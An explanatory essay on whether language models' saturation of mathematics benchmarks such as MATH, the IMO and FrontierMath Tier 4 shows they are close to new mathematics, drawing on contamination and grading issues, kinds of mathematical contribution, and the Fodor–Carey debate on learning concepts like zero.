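# Does the saturation of mathematics benchmarks show that language models are close to new mathematics?

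## Mathematics benchmarks and when they became saturated

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of mathematical questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Nearly all the systems discussed here are language models, which are programs that take in text and compute a likely continuation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. Between 2021 and 2026, the best language models went from scoring about 5% on a set of high-school competition problems to scoring 97.6% on a set that professional mathematicians had written from their own research. Some people take this as a sign that the models will soon contribute new mathematics. Others reply that even a hard test consists of questions somebody has already answered, so high scores are weak evidence that a model can answer questions nobody has.

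### Training and testing

A language model consists of a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developers run text through the model token by token (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then shifts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would have got a higher probability. This process is repeated a great many times. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) reports that even a small model, the one-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2, learned from up to nine trillion tokens of web text and code.

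After pretraining, models go through post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program or a person grades the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make highly graded attempts more likely. Mathematics suits this kind of training because a grader can tell whether an attempt is correct. Zeng and colleagues credit much of the progress of the past few years to such training and to large supplies of good worked solutions, some of which the models now write themselves.

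After training, a model's weights stop changing. At test time, the model can still write out pages of working before it answers and, if the tester allows it, run programs and look at the results.

An ordinary test uses questions that are new to the model but resemble its training data, such as another algebra competition problem after it has trained on thousands of them. An out-of-distribution test uses questions that differ in kind from the training data. Such questions can be easy. Zeng and colleagues, for example, trained models on arithmetic without zero and then tested them on sums containing zero. A very hard Olympiad problem, on the other hand, can still closely resemble the training data. For the strongest commercial models, nobody outside the companies can say with confidence which questions are out-of-distribution, because the companies keep most details of training private.

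Contamination is the cruder worry that the test questions or their solutions were in the training data. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, follow the mathematician Terence Tao in describing a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution that is already in the literature. Towards the other end, it applies or recombines known results and techniques, which can be legitimate research. It is often hard to judge where a given solution falls. Contamination matters for any history of scores because it raises them without any gain in ability. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, attribute high scores on reasoning tests to both better models and test sets that have probably entered the training data.

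Lean is a programming language in which people (and now models) write proofs so that a computer can check every step. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) explains that if every definition and every line of a proof is rewritten as Lean code, and the code represents the problem faithfully and compiles, then the theorem is correct. Humans still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one they meant. Most of the benchmarks below do not use Lean, since their questions have short answers that a program can compare with a stored one. Lean is useful for marking proofs, especially when the problem is open and no stored answer exists.

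### From school problems to the Olympiad

In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that a bright middle-school student can solve in two to eight steps. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, children between nine and twelve scored 60% on the exam and OpenAI's model scored 55%. Two years later GPT-4 scored 92%, and the benchmark was saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them or shows progress. People in the field often put the threshold at around 90%, though there is no fixed rule.

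The MATH dataset, also from 2021, took a little longer to saturate. It holds 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that the best models at the time scored 5% and an average computer science PhD student about 40%. Zeng and colleagues recall that the creators of MATH considered mathematical skill "notably resistant to model scaling", meaning that larger models did not bring the improvement seen on other tasks. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8%. By then, more than model size had changed. OpenAI had worked on MATH with process supervision, which gives a model feedback on each step of a solution and not only on the final answer, and o1 wrote long chains of working before answering.

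Attention then moved to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual contest for the world's best school students, which has six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six. That score would earn a silver medal, but people had to translate the questions into a formal language by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on its three problems. In 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six in plain language and within the time limit, a gold-medal score. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) notes that the official judges graded AI solutions in 2025 by the same criteria as contestants' solutions.

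### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, the non-profit research organisation behind that remark, had already announced a harder benchmark, *FrontierMath*, in November 2024 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). Epoch worked with more than 60 mathematicians to produce its several hundred original, unpublished problems, because the top models were already scoring above 90% on GSM8K and MATH. It tested six leading models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none solved more than 2% of the problems.

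The problems come in tiers. Tier 1 is roughly hard undergraduate work and olympiad problems, Tier 2 is graduate level, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems of an early PhD, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Tier 4 followed in July 2025, and Epoch AI describes it as research-level mathematics. Its problem writers are mostly professors and postdocs. Each spent some weeks on a small research project in their own field and compressed the result into a single question. Epoch asked the participants in its 2025 symposium for a problem that tests mastery of a particular technique from their own research.

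Every tier uses the same format, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes in full. The model receives the question and the type of the answer, such as an integer. It may reason in text and run Python programs, each for at most 30 seconds, using up to a million tokens in total. It then submits a short Python function that takes no input and returns the answer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. Besiroglu and colleagues also wanted the answers to be "guessproof", meaning large numbers or complicated mathematical objects that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing without doing the mathematics. For example, the answer to one public problem was 281718171540 before Epoch corrected an error in the problem's wording, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

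Tier 4 problems resemble research in content but are graded like exam questions. Someone has already worked out the answer, and the grade depends only on one exact value, so a model can get credit without justifying its reasoning. When Tier 4 appeared, models had together solved three of its problems, and 量子位 reports that those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not justified. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a later case in which GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before, apparently by using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known that the preprint existed.

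FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, but contamination is still hard to rule out because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to much of it, including 28 of the 48 non-public problems in the original Tier 4. Epoch holds back the rest, so comparing scores on the two sets gives a rough check. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. On Tiers 1 to 3, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant. The samples are too small to rule out a modest advantage from access, but there is no sign that access explains most of the score.

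### The record

Epoch's pages support most of the usual account of how quickly models improved on FrontierMath, but the earliest Tier 4 scores date from July 2025, not April, as is sometimes reported. Tier 4 did not yet exist in April. According to Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 20% of the first three tiers that month, and Epoch's staff then began creating a fourth. For Tier 4, Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3% for o4-mini and 0% for most other leading models. 量子位 gives about 5% as the best score at launch, a difference of less than one problem.

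Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48, including four that no AI had solved before. Epoch's scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 appear in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The most recent Tier 4 figure is OpenAI's own, from *GPT-6 Astra*.

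The version column matters because scores on versions 1 and 2 of FrontierMath are not directly comparable. In June 2026 Epoch replaced version 1 with version 2, in which it had corrected or removed many faulty problems.

| Benchmark | Version | Date | Best result | System | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | – | 2021 | about 5% | best models at release | Heidelberg Laureate Forum |
| MATH | – | 2024 | 94.8% | o1 | Heidelberg Laureate Forum |
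| IMO | – | 2024 | 4 of 6 problems | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Heidelberg Laureate Forum |
| IMO | – | 2025 | 5 of 6 problems | OpenAI and Google DeepMind systems | Heidelberg Laureate Forum |
| FrontierMath (before Tier 4) | first release | Nov 2024 | under 2% | six models | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | v1 | spring 2026 | 50% | GPT-5.4 Pro | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | v2 | June 2026 | 87% | Claude Fable 5 | The Decoder |
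| FrontierMath Tier 4 | v1 | July 2025 | 6.3% | o4-mini | Wolf |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | v1 | autumn 2025 | 13% | GPT-5 Pro | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | v1 | Jan 2026 | 31% | GPT-5.2 Pro | The Decoder |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | v1 | spring 2026 | 38% | GPT-5.4 Pro | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | v2 | June 2026 | 88% | Claude Fable 5 | The Decoder |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | v2 | Sept 2026 | 97.6% | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |

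The rise from 38% to 88% within a few months of 2026 therefore reflects both better models and better questions, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The final figure, 97.6%, is easier to interpret. Version 2 of Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of which Epoch has made public, and its scores normally refer to the other 41. Each problem is worth about 2.4 points, so 97.6% means 40 out of 41, which leaves almost no room for higher scores.

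Fable 5 also scored about the same on Tier 4 as on the three easier tiers, so by the summer of 2026 the difficulty ranking that mathematicians had built into the benchmark no longer predicted where this model would fail.

A single run understates what a model can solve, so Epoch also counts the problems that any model has solved in any run. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), the best single run on FrontierMath in October 2025 scored 29%, while models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. The cumulative figure turned out to predict later single-run scores fairly well. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, fourteen months after its launch. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier models had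 always looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

### The question

Zeng and colleagues begin their conclusion by saying that mathematical benchmarks are saturating quickly and asking whether this suggests that today's models are "close to contributing meaningful new advances in the field".

Those who answer yes point out that models now solve problems that can take specialists weeks, and that the hardest test anyone could devise in 2025 was saturated in little more than a year. They argue that solving such a problem takes much the same skills as a step of research, so a model that has run out of problems with known answers should be nearly ready for problems whose answers are unknown.

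Zeng and colleagues reply that the successful models have, as far as anyone can tell, trained on large amounts of mathematics similar in kind and complexity to the test problems, so their scores do not show that they can go beyond the structures they learned in training. Meaningfully extending human mathematics seems to require that ability, and the small models in Zeng and colleagues' experiment lacked it even for a concept as simple as zero.

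## What counts as a new contribution, and what extending a concept means

"Contributing to mathematics" covers several activities, and models may be close to one of them and far from another. In The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), an interview that first ran in the New York Times, Lauren Williams of Harvard University describes the usual stages of research. Somebody comes up with a big question whose study might guide the field, somebody develops a framework that breaks it into smaller, more tractable questions, and somebody solves those questions and proves the solutions correct. Williams helps run First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on questions from its mathematicians' own unpublished research. She says the team tests only the solving, because that is the easiest part to measure. FrontierMath and the Olympiad also test only the solving,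 since their questions are already formulated.

### Kinds of contribution

Recombination is solving a problem by combining known ideas and techniques in a new way. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that no fourth power is the sum of three fourth powers, no fifth power the sum of four fifth powers, and so on upwards. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found a counterexample for fifth powers by computer in 1966: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. The fourth-power case stayed open until 1988, because the numbers are too large for a blind search. Noam Elkies split the problem into a family of elliptic curves (equations whose solutions can be combined to make further solutions). He worked out which curves might have a solution and had a computer search only those. The search found 2,682,440⁴ + 15,365,639⁴ + 18,796,760⁴ = 20,615,673⁴. Elliptic curves and computer searches were both known techniques, and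 Elkies combined them to settle a question that had been open for 219 years.

Mathematicians also carry techniques from one field into another. Zeev Dvir, a computer scientist, did so in 2008 for a problem in geometry. Take a space whose coordinates are remainders modulo a prime p, so that a space with n coordinates has exactly pⁿ points and every line has p points. Suppose a set contains at least one full line in every direction. Must it fill some fixed share of the space, however large p is? Geometers had only partial answers. Dvir used polynomials, which were standard tools in the theory of error-correcting codes, and his argument takes four steps:

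1. If the set were too small, a polynomial of degree below p would have more coefficients to choose than the set has points. One could then choose coefficients, not all zero, that make the polynomial zero at every point of the set.
2. Along any line inside the set, this polynomial becomes a polynomial in one variable, of degree below p but with p zeros. That is only possible if all its coefficients along the line are zero.
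3. The leading coefficient along a line depends only on the line's direction, and the set contains a line in every direction. So the highest-degree part of the original polynomial is zero in every direction.
4. A polynomial of degree below p can be zero everywhere only if all its coefficients are zero, and the highest-degree part has some that are not. This is a contradiction, so the set must have at least pⁿ/n! points.

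Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, brings up this case in an interview with Epoch AI that predates the famous AI proofs of 2026. The polynomial method became very influential, and he suggests judging whether a proof contains a really new idea by waiting five years and counting the results that other people have proved with it. But he doesn't think the line between old and new techniques is sharp. He says a new technique is arguably a hundred different things that somebody has put together.

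A good conjecture can be worth more than most proofs. In the early 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used a computer to study elliptic curves. Each curve has a rank, which measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are and is hard to find. It is much easier to count a curve's solutions modulo a prime p. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer plotted these counts against the rank, saw a pattern, and conjectured that the counts determine the rank. They had no proof, but the conjecture has guided number theorists ever since. According to He, it was still open in the autumn of 2026.

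Proving a statement also involves guessing other statements. A mathematician has to think of a lemma, an intermediate statement that is true, provable and useful, and once the right lemma is found, its proof is sometimes routine. Litt calls even realising that such a statement could exist "a very reasoning-intensive activity". He therefore interprets benchmark scores differently for people and models. A person who tackles a hard problem knows little of the literature and has to discover the intermediate results, whereas a model that has memorised the literature already has them. The same question therefore tests reasoning in a person but mostly knowledge in a model. He thinks a person who scored as well as the models on FrontierMath would probably be a very successful researcher, which the models were not.

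Epoch's Greg Burnham offers some evidence for this in the same interview. FrontierMath's problems are rated for background knowledge, execution (how long and fiddly the solution is) and creativity. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems with higher background and execution ratings, but its scores did not correlate with the creativity rating. GPT-5 and other models showed the same pattern. These are 2025 models, and the benchmark's hardest tier is now saturated, so there are hardly any failures left to check for the pattern.

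Concept extension goes further, because the mathematician ends up with a concept that nobody had at the start. Renaissance algebraists had a formula for cubic equations. For x³ = 15x + 4, which has the solution 4, the formula gives

x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121),

and no number known at the time had a negative square. In 1572 Rafael Bombelli calculated with √−1 anyway, using the ordinary rules of arithmetic and the rule that its square is −1. He found that the two cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, which add up to 4. Bombelli had no account of what √−1 stood for. Mathematicians supplied one more than two centuries later, when they began to treat such numbers as points in a plane.

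Theory building is the creation of definitions and frameworks that explain why statements are true. After finding formulas for equations of the third and fourth degree, mathematicians looked for one for the fifth, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots exists. His proof left open why some fifth-degree equations can still be solved this way. For example, taking a fifth root solves x⁵ = 2, but no combination of arithmetic and roots solves x⁵ − x − 1 = 0. Évariste Galois, who died in 1832, attached to each equation a group, which consists of the ways of swapping its solutions that preserve every algebraic relation between them. The structure of the group determines whether arithmetic and roots are enough to solve the equation, which explains why general formulas exist only up to the fourth degree.

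Galois's theory also let mathematicians ask questions that nobody could have asked before, such as which groups can arise from equations. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, another member of the First Proof team, says that mathematicians tend to judge a contribution by the questions that come out of it. That judgment can take a long time. Patel points out in *Terence Tao*, his interview with the mathematician, that Copernicus's model of circular orbits around the sun was less accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred model, so a test of predictions would have favoured the wrong theory. Reinforcement learning needs a grade soon after the attempt, but the right grade for a new theory may not be known for decades.

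### How to recognise something new

Most judgements of whether a model has had a new idea have been informal. Martin Hairer, a 2014 Fields medallist who works on First Proof, said in the February 2026 interview that he had not seen "any plausible example" of a language model coming up with "a genuinely new idea and/or concept". He had seen answers from ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think to the team's research questions, and was sometimes impressed by how well a model strung known arguments together with a few calculations in between.

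Hairer had given a reason the year before. In Nazarbayev University's *Martin Hairer at ISAAC 2025* (2025), he says that AI takes its knowledge from the internet and looks for the most plausible answer, which is why it makes up references that look right but do not exist. This is a fair description of pretraining, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct attempt however implausible it looked beforehand. His reason is therefore weaker than the observation it is meant to explain. The observation also predates all the famous AI proofs of 2026, so finding out whether they contain new concepts requires examining the proofs themselves.

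Litt was more specific about what would change his mind. He would look for an interesting new definition, a good question or a newly conjectured phenomenon, a theory, or a technique with no precursor he could find in the literature. At the time of the interview, he had seen none of these from a model, though he had been surprised that reasoning models could reliably apply well-known techniques.

Several people have tried to turn such impressions into a standard. One such standard is the Birch Test, named after Birch of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. According to He, participants in a 2023 programme at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge proposed it, half-jokingly, as a benchmark for AI-driven discovery after watching a recorded lecture by Birch. A discovery passes if it is automatic (the AI generates it without human guidance), interpretable (concrete enough to state as a conjecture)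 and non-trivial (hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on).

He lists results that fell short of the test, several of them his own. In 2017 he trained a neural network to predict Hodge numbers, which describe the shape of certain geometric spaces, and it soon passed 90% accuracy. Nobody could extract a theorem or an idea from it, so it was not interpretable. Researchers at DeepMind used neural networks to find new relations between quantities that describe knots, but He counts this as trivial under the test because the same researchers proved the relations themselves. The result that came closest is a pattern in the solution counts of elliptic curves, the same kind of data that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer had plotted. He and three colleagues averaged the counts over many curves of equal rank and saw waves that look like a flock of starlings. Number theorists are still working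 on these "murmurations", but people steered the search, so the discovery was not automatic.

According to He, no major conjecture from an AI has passed the test, though he also describes the AI solutions of 2026 as automatic, interpretable and hardly trivial. These claims are consistent because the test is for new conjectures, and the solutions answer questions that people had posed. Oddly, a system that posed a deep conjecture and proved it the same afternoon would fail the test, as the knot result did, because it would leave mathematicians nothing to work on.

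Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, offered a more general scheme in *The Creative Mind* (1990), which distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity searches within an established style of thinking, which she called a conceptual space. Transformational creativity changes the space, so that people can have thoughts they could not have had before. One of her examples is geometry without Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Under this scheme, Elkies and Dvir were mostly combining, Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer were exploring, and Bombelli was transforming.

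The scheme works only if we can say where the space ends. Almost no new definition is transformational if a model's space is everything it could write in Lean, but almost every one is if the space is only the concepts in its training data. Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. Testing whether a model can come up with zero can only show the first kind of novelty. A model that worked out zero without having seen it would have done something remarkable, but it would not have added anything to mathematics. The strongest commercial models cannot be tested this way, because zero appears throughout their training data.

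William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, thought this way of judging contributions missed the point. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he starts from the question of how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems, as Collas (2026) recalls in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*. His evidence came partly from his own career. As a young man he proved a string of strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and other mathematicians soon left the subject. Later, in three-dimensional geometry, he put more effort into sharing his way of thinking, and the field grew. He also discussed the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved in 1976 with extensive computer calculation. In his view, few people doubted the theorem, and the complaints came from a wish to understand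 why it was true.

The proofs of 2026 have revived that complaint. In September twenty-five Fields medallists wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). They were responding to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says that mathematicians have found it very difficult to extract any understanding from the 166-page proof. Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge admitted that he did not yet fully understand parts of the argument that Claude had worked out. Hindustan Times'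 *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) observes that a proof used to convince people and explain the result to them at the same time, because checking it meant following its reasoning. With Lean, a computer can check a proof without anyone following the reasoning.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, conclude that the AI's work isn't a proof because a proof has to be something people can share and learn from. This seems to settle by definition whether a proof gives people understanding, which Thurston treated as a question of fact. He could accept the four-colour theorem and still want an explanation. Understanding can also come after the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Navier–Stokes proof taught mathematicians little as it stood, but that it could help the field after some serious rewriting.

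### Fodor's argument that learners cannot gain new concepts

The standards above are ways of recognising a new concept when one appears. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no learner can acquire one at all, at least not of the kind that makes its thinking more powerful. His target was the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children pass through stages and that the logic available at each stage is stronger than the logic of the stage before. A logic is stronger if it can express things that the weaker one cannot. Zeng and colleagues use Fodor's argument to frame their question about language models. It runs roughly as follows:

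1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about what the concept applies to and check the hypothesis against examples.
2. A learner can form a hypothesis only in a system of representation that it already has. This need not be English; Fodor thought that people have an inner "language of thought".
3. The hypothesis is correct only if it picks out what the concept picks out. A learner who can form the correct hypothesis can therefore already express the concept.
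4. So learning never adds to what a learner can express. It can attach a new word to a combination of old concepts, and that is all.

Any concept that the old ones cannot express must then be innate or come from something other than learning, such as the maturing of the brain. Fodor accepted that this makes most of the concepts behind simple everyday words innate.

The first premise is the obvious one to attack, particularly for neural networks, because training only adjusts weights, without forming or testing a hypothesis. But a follower of Fodor has a good answer. The network's design fixes which functions its weights could compute, and training only selects one of them. On this view, a network that learns arithmetic with zero could express zero from the start, in the sense that some setting of its weights would have produced the right answers.

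But that answer makes the conclusion much less threatening to anyone who hopes machines will produce new mathematics. Lean consists of a fixed language and a small set of logical rules. In 2019 Kevin Buzzard, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot defined perfectoid spaces in it, as He recounts. Peter Scholze won the Fields Medal partly for these spaces, which mathematicians regard as a great conceptual advance. In Fodor's sense they were expressible long before Scholze, since anyone with the logical foundations could have written out the definition, though nobody did. The hard part was finding this definition among the endless others that one could write down, and Fodor's argument puts no limit on how good a learner can become at finding such definitions.

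### Carey's reply and its critics

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, rejects the claim that learners must be able to express a concept before they learn it. Her main example is counting. By her account, infants have two ways of representing quantity. They can keep track of up to three or four individual objects exactly, and they can compare larger collections approximately, but neither is enough to represent exactly seven.

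Many children who can recite the numbers up to ten still fail the "give me N" task, in which an experimenter asks for, say, three toys. At that age the words are just an ordered list to them. Over the following months a child learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three" and often "four", by linking each word to small sets that she can keep track of. Then she can suddenly give the right number for larger words too, without having learned them one by one. Carey's explanation is that the child notices that, for the words she knows, moving one word along the list goes with adding one object. She extends this to the rest of the list, so that "seven" comes to mean one more than "six".

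Carey calls this process bootstrapping. The number words are placeholders, symbols that the child uses in a fixed order before they mean anything, and the order provides a structure that the child's earlier concepts of quantity lacked. Bombelli's use of √−1 looks similar, because he had rules for the symbol well before anybody had a concept of what it meant.

In *Giving the Boot to the Bootstrap* (2006), the psychologists Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield argued that the final step takes for granted what Carey wants to explain. A number system could work like the hours on a clock, so that after some large number the next one is "one" again. In everything the child has seen, moving one word along goes with adding one object, which fits the clock-like system as well as the endless sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on. To choose the endless one, she must already know that the sequence never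 loops back, and that is a large part of knowing what the natural numbers are. Bootstrapping would then work only for a child who already had the concept, which is a particular case of Fodor's point.

One reply, from the philosophers Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence in 2008, is that this is the ordinary problem of induction. Any finite set of examples fits endlessly many rules, whether the subject is numbers or dogs, and children somehow learn about dogs. In 2012 Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman built a computer model of how children learn number words. The program started with some basic operations, such as comparing small sets and moving to the next word in a list, and searched for simple rules that fitted examples of number words in use. It went through stages much like a child's and then jumped to a rule for counting in general. The program could also represent clock-like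 rules, but these were more complicated than the evidence justified.

The program reproduces the sudden jump that Carey describes, and its preference for simplicity answers Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield. Fodor would have accepted it too, because the program could build the counting rule out of its basic operations from the beginning. For language models, the practical question in this dispute is what it takes to get from the symbols to the concept. A model that has read a lot of text has a large supply of symbols in a structured order, and Zeng and colleagues designed their zero experiment partly to test whether such a supply helps.

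### Zero as the test case

Zero is a good test because its history is long and the concept is simple. Babylonian scribes wrote numbers in base 60, and the value of a sign depended on its position. They wrote 61, which is one sixty and one unit, as two ones side by side. 3,601 is one 3,600, no sixties and one unit, so it also comes out as two ones unless something marks the empty place between them. Zeng and colleagues trace the origin of zero to this system, around 1800 BC. At first scribes left at most a gap, and a special mark came into regular use only many centuries later. They did not calculate with the mark, and they usually left it off the end of a number, so readers had to tell 1 from 60 by context.

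In 628 the Indian astronomer Brahmagupta treated zero as a number. He defined it as the result of subtracting a number from itself and gave rules for adding, subtracting and multiplying with it. Some of these rules must hold if the old laws of arithmetic are to apply to zero. For example, 5 × (3 − 3) should equal 5 × 3 − 5 × 3, which is 15 − 15, so 5 × 0 has to be 0. The old laws do not determine zero divided by zero, because every number gives zero when multiplied by zero. Brahmagupta held that the answer is zero, but mathematicians today leave the expression undefined.

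All the parties to the debate can find support in this history. Zero fits Carey's pattern, since the symbol was used in writing long before it had a meaning in arithmetic (though the Indian zero need not descend from the Babylonian mark). But Brahmagupta's definition uses only "number" and "subtract", which everyone had, so Fodor could say that zero had been expressible all along. Someone who knows only 1, 2, 3 and so on can easily state the condition "a number that changes nothing when you add it", but would conclude that no number meets it. People took a long time to accept that something does, and to go on calculating with it. Division by zero shows the difficulty that Rips and his colleagues pointed to, since knowledge of the old numbers doesn't fully settle how the new one behaves.

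In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the models are in roughly the position the Babylonians were in, because they see 0 in training only as a digit in numbers such as 10 and are then tested on it as a number in its own right. It would be harsh to expect much of them, since the same step took people more than 2,400 years. Zeng and colleagues mention a suggestion that the idea of nirvana helps explain why it happened in India, so culture may have mattered as much as anyone's cleverness. Greek mathematicians proved that there are infinitely many primes and worked out the volume of a sphere without treating zero as a number. People can be superb at solving problems and still lack a simple concept, so success at solving problems is weak evidence of having such concepts.

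### Near to which kind?

Models have already answered open problems by recombination and by carrying techniques between fields. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's roughly 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points in the plane. According to He, it used methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in such problems did not usually use, which is close to what Dvir did. Models have had much less success in proposing conjectures, as the Birch Test shows. Concept extension is hard to study in commercial models because their training data already contain most of the concepts that could be used to test them, so the evidence has to come from controlled settings. A theory that a model produced this year might also not be recognisable as important for a decade or more.

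Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then joined OpenAI's safety team, expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" very soon at what professional mathematicians currently do. He said this in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, for which the reporter also spoke to about twenty other mathematicians. Even those who thought AI might eventually surpass people at every mathematical task objected to calling mathematics "solved" at that point, arguing that only some of its goals are about open problems.

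He is inclined to think that the kinds of contribution lie on one scale. He argues that solving an open problem already takes creativity, so he sees no reason why many such steps could not lead to new fields. Litt's hundred things put together support the same view, and if the two are right, progress on recombination is progress towards the rest. But even experts find it hard to tell when enough small steps amount to a theory. Before the proofs of 2026, Litt predicted that no AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous questions, including Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis) on its own within ten years. He presumed that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need objects and theories that did not yet exist. The hypothesis has now been proved, so either Alpöge and Claude created some of those objects, or the proof needed less new theory than Litt presumed.

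## The argument that saturation means research ability is close

The case for expecting new mathematics from the models that saturated the benchmarks has four premises:

1. High scores reflect mathematical ability, as opposed to recall or lucky guesses.
2. The problems on the hardest benchmarks demand what research demands.
3. A model that can solve problems with known answers can also solve problems that nobody has solved.
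4. Models will go on improving about as fast as they have so far.

The conclusion is that models will soon contribute new mathematics. If the first three premises were true without qualification, a model that scores 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 would already be a research mathematician, and the fourth premise would be unnecessary. But people who make the argument tend to accept that benchmark problems are only somewhat like research and that ability carries over only in part. They expect further progress to make up the difference. So the argument can still hold if a premise is partly false, as long as progress is fast enough.

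### Recall, guessing and faulty answers

Lucky guesses are the easiest explanation to rule out, because Epoch AI chose FrontierMath's answers to be guessproof. It assumes a random guesser would score about zero, even over many attempts.

Recall is harder to exclude, because OpenAI has much of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's comparison of results on problems OpenAI has and problems it lacks is a weaker check on Tiers 1 to 3 than on Tier 4, where Epoch held back whole problems. According to Epoch, OpenAI had all 290 private questions in Tiers 1 to 3 and lacked only the solutions to 53 of them. OpenAI could have worked out those solutions or trained on similar questions, though there is no sign that it did.

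Anthropic's results provide a better check, because OpenAI's access is exclusive and Anthropic has had to develop its models without it. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about 75%, The Decoder reports. OpenAI's access can't explain the higher score.

A model may still know a paper that contains most of a solution, as GPT-5.4 Pro apparently did when it used a 2011 preprint. This kind of recall casts doubt on whether the model can invent methods, but much less on whether it can do useful mathematics, since a mathematician who had found the preprint would have used it too.

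Answer-only grading is a more serious problem, because a model can reach the right answer without proving it. Suppose a question asks how many objects of a certain kind have size 100. A model can write a program that counts them for sizes 1 to 10, find a formula that fits the counts, and put in 100. The formula may well be right, but without a proof it is a conjecture.

In 2025, language models were much better at getting answers than at writing proofs. Garre, Knutsen and colleagues (2026) note in *Riemann-Bench* that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) when it could run Python. Every AIME answer is a whole number. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asked for proofs, and o4-mini and four other commercial models produced no completely correct solutions, according to an opinion article by a mathematics professor in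 Today Headline. IMO problems are also harder, so the need for proofs doesn't explain the whole difference.

The gap has narrowed since. In January 2026 several mathematicians reviewed GPT-5.2 Pro's Tier 4 solutions. The Decoder describes their verdicts as mostly positive, though some found the explanations imprecise.

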